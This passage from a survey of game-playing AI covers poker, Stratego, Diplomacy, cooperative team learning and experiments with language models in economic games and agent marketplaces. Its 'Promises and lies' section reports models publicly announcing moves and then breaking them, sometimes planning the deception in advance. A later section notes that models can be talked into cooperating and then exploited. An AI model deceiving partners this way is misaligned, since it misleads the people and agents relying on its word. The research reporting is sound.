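2. At each information set, the program works out what each action would earn on average if both players otherwise kept to their current strategies. It subtracts what the player's current mix earns there.
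3. It multiplies the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that situation, leaving out the player's own earlier choices. The result is the counterfactual regret.
4. It adds this to a running total, and the player's next strategy follows from the totals by regret matching.

Here are the first three rounds for player 1's opening move with a jack, the worst card. The table leaves out the weight in step 3 because it is always 1/3 here, the chance of getting a jack.

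| Round | Chance of betting | Payoff from betting | Payoff from checking | Total regret, betting | Total regret, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |

In round 1, a random opponent folds half the time, so bluffing looks good. By round 2, the opponent has learned to call with a queen or a king, and the bluff loses 2. In round 4, player 1 does not bluff. That makes calling with a queen less attractive, and eventually bluffing is worthwhile again.

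The weights matter when player 2 holds a queen and faces a bet. In round 3, player 1 bets 75% of the time with a king and 37.5% with a jack, so a player 1 who bets is twice as likely to hold a king as a jack. Calling loses 2/3 of a chip on average and folding loses 1 chip, so player 2 should call. If a king were three times as likely as a jack, calling would also lose 1 chip on average.

The strategies keep oscillating, but their averages approach an equilibrium, as with ordinary regret matching. *OpenSpiel* (2019) explains that the averages still converge because reducing regret separately at each information set also reduces a player's average regret over the whole game. Neither player needs insight into the other's psychology for this to happen. Kuhn poker has a family of equilibria, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* indexes by how often player 1 bluffs with a jack,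 from never to a third of the time. In each equilibrium, player 1 bets a king three times as often as a jack, and player 2 calls with a queen a third of the time.

### Poker against professionals

No-limit hold'em has too many decisions for any computer to visit them all. Brown and Sandholm (2017) therefore had their program, Libratus, first solve a simplified game that treats similar hands and bets as identical. In the last betting round, this reduces 2.4 billion possible hands to 1.25 million groups. The solution to the simplified game, called the blueprint, is a rough strategy for the whole game. From the third betting round onwards, Libratus computes a finer strategy for the rest of the hand while it plays.

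The best play in a poker position depends on which hands each player would have brought to that point, whereas a chess position can be analysed without knowing how it arose. Libratus handles this by analysing a modified game in which the opponent may either play on or take a payoff equal to the blueprint's estimate of the value of the opponent's hand. It then looks for a strategy that makes playing on no better for the opponent than taking the payoff. Brown and Sandholm prove that if these estimates are off by at most $\Delta$, a perfect opponent gains at most $2\Delta$ more than it would against the best possible strategy for the parts of the game being re-solved.

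Most of Libratus's advantage over the previous champion program came from the finer strategy. The blueprint alone roughly tied with that program, while the full system beat it by 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a forced bet, and strong professionals win about 5 per 100 hands. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of them individually.

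The guarantee does not hold with six players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the problem with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be far from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player computes a different one, the spots they choose will probably not be evenly spaced. CFR still keeps each player's regret low, and *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) supports the claim that it also stops using clearly inferior strategies, but neither property ensures that a player will win.

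Their six-player program, Pluribus, still won. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In another 10,000 hands, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus, and the professionals lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. The evidence is weaker than for Libratus, but both results are statistically significant. Computing the blueprint would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

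The strongest poker program with published results in 2026 is probably GTO Wizard AI, which also learned by self-play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Libratus faced different opponents, so their winning margins do not show which program is better.

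General language models are catching up with specialized poker programs but still lose to them. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI without tools. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as much as a player who always folds. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.3, lost 16. It misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. It also re-raised before the flop only with its best hands, so an observant opponent would know when it held one.

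Written advice helps considerably. For *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), human experts wrote a library of poker guidance, and a fixed program selected the parts relevant to each decision and ruled out poor actions. GPT-5.5's loss against GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. But GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent, so these scores miss some weaknesses that an adaptive opponent could exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium player but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern.

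### Stratego and the limits of the guarantee

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways. That is too many for methods that track every arrangement an opponent might have. In April 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this result overstated DeepNash's strength, because most top players had left the site and its opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they are not neutral, but DeepNash's record of 19 wins and 9 losses at the 2023 world championship also suggests it was strong but not unbeatable.

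They gave their own program, Ataraxos, a harder test. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played it 20 times over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt, and he received extra money for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

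Ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies in such games, as the bluffing rates did in Kuhn poker. Ataraxos limits this by penalising strategies that become too predictable. Training starts with a strong penalty and large changes to the strategy, and later reduces both. During play, Ataraxos samples many possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, simulates the game from each one and adjusts its next move.

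The same broad approach now works with little computing hardware. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play a two-player strategy game with a partly hidden map, using only wins and losses as rewards. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

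Even in two-player zero-sum games, programs only approximate a minimax strategy, and there is no proof of how close large neural networks come. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat programs that had initially defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. In Go, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that beat the superhuman program KataGo in more than 97% of games, and human experts could copy its method. A long series like Niemeijer's, against opponents who are trying to find weaknesses, is therefore better evidence that a program is hard to exploit than a high ranking is.

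### Diplomacy needs a model of people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then all move at once. They need allies to advance, but only one can win outright. Self-play finds strategies that work among copies of the same agent, but people may play quite differently. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin, Noam Brown and two colleagues trained an agent from scratch for the version without messages, and its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. The same approach produced superhuman play in the two-player version, where the minimax guarantee applies.

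Meta's Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented in 2022, therefore starts from a model of human play. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a person would choose action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the action's expected value. Cicero assumes that each player chooses $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Lowering $\lambda$ shifts play away from human habits and towards the actions with the highest value. Suppose people honour an agreement 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and attacking is worth 1 more than honouring it. The predicted chance of an attack is 12% with $\lambda = 5$ and 45% with $\lambda = 0.5$.

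Cicero uses these predictions to plan its moves, and the plan controls a language model that writes its messages. Meta (2022) fine-tuned that model on more than 40,000 human games. Across 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

It is less clear that Cicero won by negotiating well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), it won 20 of 24 games with people, but they could reliably tell that it was a program, and it was less persuasive than human players. The researchers also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count towards winning), and the effect could have been zero, whereas playing as France instead of Russia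 gained 2.8. Messages may matter more among people, who can be charmed or offended, but these results suggest that Cicero's strength was mostly tactical.

Two agents that also combined self-play with a model of human choices ranked first and third in a 2022 tournament of Diplomacy without messages, which had 200 games and 62 human players. General language models have had easier tests. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a much smaller model, with error rates of 6% to 14%. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by 0.65 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since no people took part, these results do not show whether such models could match Cicero.

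### Training a team together

When all agents share one reward, the obstacle is usually coordination. The common arrangement is central training with local execution. During training in a simulator, the learning program can use everything that any agent sees. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations, as a Dec-POMDP requires. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this arrangement from training every agent separately and from controlling the whole team centrally during play.

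Much of this research used small battles from StarCraft II, in which each unit on one side is a separate agent with a limited field of view. With ten units and ten actions each, there are $10^{10}$ joint actions, too many to compare at every step. Value factorization avoids comparing them by splitting the team's expected reward $Q$ into one part per agent. In the simplest version, which Peter Sunehag and colleagues proposed in 2017,

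$$Q(h, a) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i),$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and $a_i$ is its action. Each agent then chooses the action with the highest $Q_i$, and together these choices maximise the sum. QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the parts in more complicated ways, as long as raising any $Q_i$ never lowers the total.

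This does not work for every task. Suppose two units can each attack, hold or retreat. If both attack, the team gets 10; if only one attacks, the team gets −15; otherwise it gets 0. When the partner acts at random, attacking averages about −6.7, while holding or retreating averages −5. Units trained with a sum fitted to random play therefore learn not to attack, and the team misses the 10. QMIX cannot represent these rewards exactly either, because whether attacking is better than holding depends on what the partner does.

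High scores in the StarCraft battles were also weaker evidence of skill than they seemed. In 2022, Benjamin Ellis and colleagues showed that teams could win a fair share of battles on many of the standard maps even when units chose actions based only on how much time had passed. The battles were so similar that a memorised sequence of moves was often enough. Their revised benchmark varies the units and starting positions.

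### Playing with strangers

In Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and give each other limited hints. Sokota and colleagues report that teams made up entirely of Ataraxos players averaged 24.65 out of 25 with two players and 24.86 with three. The players on each team had trained together, so these scores do not measure how well they would play with other partners.

One team can agree, for example, that a hint about red cards means "play your newest card", while another may use blue for the same purpose. As with Gemini 3 Pro's light signal, both conventions work equally well, and training produces one or the other by chance.

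In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues measured how much scores fell when they paired agents from separate training runs of the same method. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, including scores for a method from 2021.

| Training method | With its usual partner | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-play, best version | 24.1 | 22.1 |
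| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 |

Other-play randomly swaps the names of the colours for one partner during training, so a convention that depends on "red" no longer works. In a simpler game, two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match only one time in nine. Agents trained by other-play treat those nine levers as interchangeable and choose the tenth, which earns 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

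Off-belief learning instead trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they came from a simple known strategy, such as random play. A hint then conveys only what it literally reveals about the cards. Each further round of training starts from the strategy that the previous round produced, so separate runs arrive at similar conventions.

Even so, a new partner from another run of the same method is fairly similar to the partners an agent trained with. When 20 people played with the 2020 agents, the other-play agent averaged about 16 points and the self-play agent about 9, both far below their scores with their usual partners.

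Self-play agents have the same weakness in the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen and there are no hidden cards. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that these agents did very well together but poorly with people, because they expected their partner to move as efficiently as they did. Training with a model of human players, based on recorded games, improved the results. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues used no human data. They trained a varied group of self-play agents, kept unskilled early versions of each, and then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent scored higher with people than self-play agents did, and people preferred it as a partner.

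### What a fixed game leaves out

In all these experiments, the rules, the rewards and who could play were decided in advance. Ataraxos learned from 163 million simulated games, and Sokota and colleagues recommend their approach for problems that have a fast, accurate simulator. A warehouse operator may not have one, especially if it needs to simulate competitors' robots.

The designs also ruled out some of the behaviour that matters most among rival firms. Brown and Sandholm chose two-player poker partly because opponents cannot collude in it. In the six-player tests, the professionals played under aliases, and the copies of Pluribus had no information about who their opponents were, so they could not deliberately collude against the human. Players could not propose new rules, make binding contracts or enter under a second name.

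A score also measures only the goal that the game's designer chose, so in the 2021 Hanabi study it did not capture people's preference for the rule-based partner. Warehouse workers' trust in a robot may affect whether they follow its lead, and so how well the team works, but a benchmark that counts only points does not reward a robot for earning that trust.

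## Experiments with language models in textbook games

Unlike the poker and Stratego programs, which each needed special training for one game, a general language model can play a new game from a written description of the rules. Researchers have therefore tested such models on games that economists have long used to study people. In one-shot games, recent models mostly choose the equilibrium action. In repeated games, many cooperate when the other player does, as people do, but their behavior varies less than people's and often doesn't depend on the stakes.

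### How the experiments work

Researchers give a model the payoffs and the results of earlier rounds, then ask it to choose. They repeat this every round and compare the choices with the equilibrium and with records of human players. The largest such study, Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, covers 25 models, 38 games and 51,906 trials. In its ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate (stay silent) and 1 if both defect (confess). If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompts label the options with neutral letters such as J and F, which change from trial to trial so that the names cannot influence the choice.

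A model can still recognise a famous payoff table when the letters labelling the choices are changed. Training data includes a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, and a model that has memorised the usual discussion may look more skilled than it is. To test for this, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time. Some of their explanations repeated reasoning that suits the prisoner's dilemma, such as defecting for safety against a competitive partner. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time.

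*Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), reports that GPT-4 and other early models often missed the best action in games with two players and two options, and that the story around the payoffs affected their choices. Results date quickly, and none of the studies below tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

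In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a shared pool, which grows and is then divided equally. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without this option. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6. If all seven agents are in one group, a player gets back $1.6/7 \approx 0.23$ tokens for each one contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing, although all would gain if everyone contributed.

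| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less than the others. The paper concludes that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. At high effort it also averaged only 37 tokens per round, while seven agents who contributed nothing and neither punished nor rewarded each other would have averaged 40. Only punishment can push the average below 40 in this game, because contributions increase the total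 number of tokens and rewards only transfer tokens between agents.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models in four one-shot games, including a public goods game and a small traveller's dilemma. The models defected throughout, with or without reasoning, as game theory predicts for selfish players. In these models, free riding no longer depends on whether the model reasons.

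Results differ when the game is repeated. De Melo and colleagues had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The newer reasoning models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% to 57% for the older models. The reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner, which always rewarded cooperation and sometimes forgave defection, but only 18% of the time with one designed to exploit them. This shows that a model can reason at length and still cooperate, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the two generations also differ in training and size.

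The free-riding result therefore holds for o1 and o3-mini in one game, but not for reasoning models in general. Whether recent models cooperate depends more on whether they will meet the same partner again. Tewolde and colleagues found that repeating a game was much less effective at getting models to cooperate when partners changed. The most effective methods were contracts that attached payments to actions and mediators that chose actions for the models that delegated to them.

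### Differences between laboratories

Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions of the game. The models differed much less in games that reward coordination or competition. In the stag hunt, a coordination game, two hunters share a large prize if both hunt the stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Models coordinated between 62% and 85% of the time across this and similar games.

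Cooperation also changed between generations, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano but rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Size matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

Affonso concludes that the laboratory that developed a model best predicts how cooperative it is, but some of the differences in cooperation may come from the opponents the models faced. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its overall rate depends heavily on its opponents. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after its opponent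 had cooperated, so its opponents can't explain its low overall rate.

The same problem affects the results for the last round, when a selfish player should defect. People still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, which Affonso interprets as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake. But Opus may simply have been playing tit-for-tat to the end, without treating the last round as special. With the response rates above, it would cooperate 57% of the time in any round if 59% of its opponents had just cooperated. De Melo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because in the last round Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners and generally defected against exploitative ones.

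The two studies report different behavior for Gemini 3. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, the model always cooperated in the last round with generous partners who had a good reputation. Their prompts described the partner's reputation, showed its facial expression after each round and presented the game as a choice between two projects. Affonso's prompts gave only rules, letters and past moves. The extra social information is the most likely reason for the difference, but neither study varied that information alone.

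Models from laboratories in the same country can differ too. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, asked models from four Chinese laboratories to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in prose. In earlier studies, each model had also turned its own strategies into code, so poor programming could be mistaken for a peaceful disposition. Here GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the code for all of them. The strategies then competed in simulated populations of 12 agents, four of each type, in which agents tended to copy those that earned more until one type took over. If payoffs had made no difference, aggressive agents would have won a third of the time. They won 1% of 500 runs with Qwen3-Max's strategies and 9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The average for the four laboratories was 5%, the same as reported for Western models. Because the models wrote aggressive strategies on request, these percentages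 measure how well the strategies performed, not how aggressive a model would choose to be.

### Contributing whatever the risk

Besides reciprocating, a cooperative agent should correctly judge whether cooperating is worth the sacrifice. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game first used to study climate cooperation. Six players each start with 40 units and may put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120 units, then with probability $p$ all players lose whatever they have left. Players keep 20 units each if they split the target equally, and $40(1-p)$ each on average if nobody contributes. Reaching the target is therefore better on average only if $p$ is above 1/2.

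In 3,950 games with five models, contributions barely followed this logic. In groups of identical models, four of the five contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

Someone who greatly fears losing everything might pay 20 units to avoid a small risk. But four of the models also paid when the risk was zero and contributing helped nobody. The researchers then replaced loaded words such as "disaster" with neutral ones, which made little difference. Adding a statement that only the agent's own final payoff mattered had a larger effect:

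| Model | Contribution at no risk | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The stated goal helps to explain why these models contributed even when they gained nothing by it, while Tewolde and colleagues' models, which the *CoopEval* prompts gave selfish goals, always defected. The stated goal did not make most models weigh the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a small amount at low risk to an equal share at high risk. When asked separately, three of the models could mostly say which plan would earn more at each level of risk, yet their own contributions hardly changed.

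The models did respond to their partners. When a model played with five scripted partners who each contributed a fixed amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in the model's contributions for every model except Grok, and risk explained at most 5%. This fits the reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma, but the responses were often poor. For example, when its partners always gave the maximum, Grok contributed another 16 units after the group had reached its target.

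Tests with identical copies of a model can hide such weaknesses. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time by contributing exactly enough. When one member was replaced with Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, the groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

### Human averages without human variety

If models played like people, researchers could use them as cheap substitutes for human subjects. One common test is the beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Under "level-$k$" theory, a level-0 player guesses at random and averages 50. A level-1 player expects this and chooses 33, a level-2 player chooses 22, and so on towards the equilibrium of 0. People's first guesses average about 37. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026)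 cites a study in which frontier models guessed about 18, well below people but still far from equilibrium.

Teo ran this game and a ten-round public goods game with 360 versions and settings of the Qwen 2.5 model family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The depth of reasoning depended on the model's size. In the public goods game, people start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less each round, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. The models cooperated more if the game had no fixed end, yet they did not defect in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo concludes that a model picks a level of reasoning to suit the type of game and sticks to it, without revising its beliefs during play.

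That conclusion doesn't extend to all newer models, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 defected in known last rounds. Qwen 2.5 is older and, at these sizes, much smaller, so fixed play may be a feature of less capable models. Adjusting the randomness of the model's output spread out its choices but did not reproduce the mix of shallow and deep reasoners found among people.

A similar gap appeared in large groups. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues used language models to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people each played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and continued with Llama 4, whose overall cooperation came closest to the human data. Cooperation among the model agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. On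 a grid of 625 players, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and the model agents 29%. But individual people varied more, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the model agents.

The researchers picked the model from nine because its averages agreed best with the human ones, so some of that agreement comes from the selection. The individual differences are a better test, because they did not choose the model to match those. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought the fluctuations in cooperation on the networks closer to the human pattern, but the agents still did not respond to their neighbours as people do.

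### Promises and lies

In the experiments above, the players could communicate only through their moves. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let five agents announce their moves before acting. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The study used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, with 20 trials for each combination of game and group.

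How often each model broke its word depended on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but did so 62% of the time in one where somebody had to volunteer to take a smaller reward for the benefit of the rest. Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99%, and GPT-5.2's from 15% to 97%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models' private plans described the deception in advance more than 90% of the time. The plans are also generated text, so they may not show what determined the choice.

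A false announcement did not always hurt the group. In one game, five diners split a bill, and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. Llama agents announced that they would order it, then almost always chose the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often but ordered the expensive dish, and earned the equilibrium payoff of 2. In a public goods game, the share of GPT-5.2's announcements that were false fell from nearly all in the first round to 1% in the ninth. Teo's models showed no such adjustment, but the agents here were more capable and rated each other's trustworthiness after every round. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others did not, which led to differences in payoffs from the first round to the last.

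Whether messages help depends on whether players can refuse to cooperate with a liar. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), Gemma 3 12B played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which 10% of moves were reversed at random. Messages let an agent explain that a defection had been an accident. After both players defected, agents not told to deceive returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. Agents told to deceive broke 84% of their promises, but their partners could respond by defecting.

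In a game with four players and a shared resource, players could not punish a deceiver without also hurting each other. A lone deceiver among three cooperative agents earned 3.8 per round without messages and 7.1 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.1 to 1.4. These results come from one small model with assigned personalities, but the same obstacle to punishment exists in any group that cannot exclude a free rider.

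### Should copies cooperate?

Copies of a model might have a reason to cooperate that people rarely have. If two agents always make the same choice, the prisoner's dilemma can end only in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and both do better by cooperating. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because an agent's choice is evidence of what the other will do. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other does, so the theory recommends defecting.

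*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidential argument to agents that are similar but not identical. Suppose each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let $b$ be the probability that if one agent switches its action, the other switches too. If both are defecting, an agent that switches to cooperation gets $2b$ on average instead of 1. If both are cooperating, an agent that switches to defection gets $b + 3(1-b) = 3 - 2b$ on average instead of 2. When $b$ is above 1/2, an agent that reasons this way expects to gain by leaving mutual defection and to lose by leaving mutual cooperation.

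The researchers gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with ten runs per score. Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning mostly referred to their own gain and hardly ever to the welfare of both players.

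The other three models did not follow this pattern. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100%, often reasoning that it had no control over the other agent's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score. A model that chooses at random can fail to match even an exact copy of itself, which weakens the premise of the argument.

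Being copies does not by itself make agents cooperate either. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, seven copies of o1-mini free-rode on each other when their prompts gave only the rules and the history. The argument affects behaviour when something draws the agents' attention to their similarity, but less so in larger groups. In the study's public goods game, the theory again predicts full cooperation above $b = 1/2$, but the models cooperated much less than in the two-player game.

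The models were also bad at judging whether a score was meaningful. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in response to high scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised such scores as noise, but still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

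When the researchers calculated real scores, the choice of test determined whether the same models cooperated. Scores based on agreement on moral dilemmas were high, and the average payoff was 1.73. Scores based on agreement on a difficult academic exam were low, and the payoff was 1.02, barely better than mutual defection. An agent that could supply its own score could therefore persuade many of these models to cooperate and then defect against them.

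## Experiments with AI agents that bargain and trade

In the textbook games, researchers set the payoffs and listed the possible moves. An agent that buys or sells for someone must also find out what that person wants, look for a partner and agree on a price. Mechanism design predicts some of the outcomes, most notably in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that some worthwhile trades will fail when values are private. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of market design from trading floors to AI agents, argues that new technology changes how much is lost because of such impossibility results but does not remove them.

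### A market run by Claude agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without asking the employees for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

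Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once, only one of which was real. In the real market and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus rather than Haiku.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
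|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

These price differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have picked better opportunities.

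A higher price only moves money from buyer to seller. Extra deals create value, but Opus agents may have taken some of theirs from Haiku agents. The four markets produced 782 deals, and the three that weren't real averaged 199, slightly more than the real one, even though two of them included Haiku agents. There is no sign here that better agents increased total trade.

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05, where 4 means fair to both sides. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from the four markets without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so participants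 may still have noticed a little.

How much advantage a stronger model has depends on the rules as well as the model. Haggling rewards skill, but in a second-price auction a buyer's agent does best by bidding what the item is worth to the buyer, and a weaker model that knows that value can do this as well as a stronger one.

### Do instructions matter?

Some employees asked their agents to be friendly and others told them to lowball. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. After adjusting for those prices, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions for sellers or buyers. Unlike the models, the instructions were not assigned at random, so people who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways.

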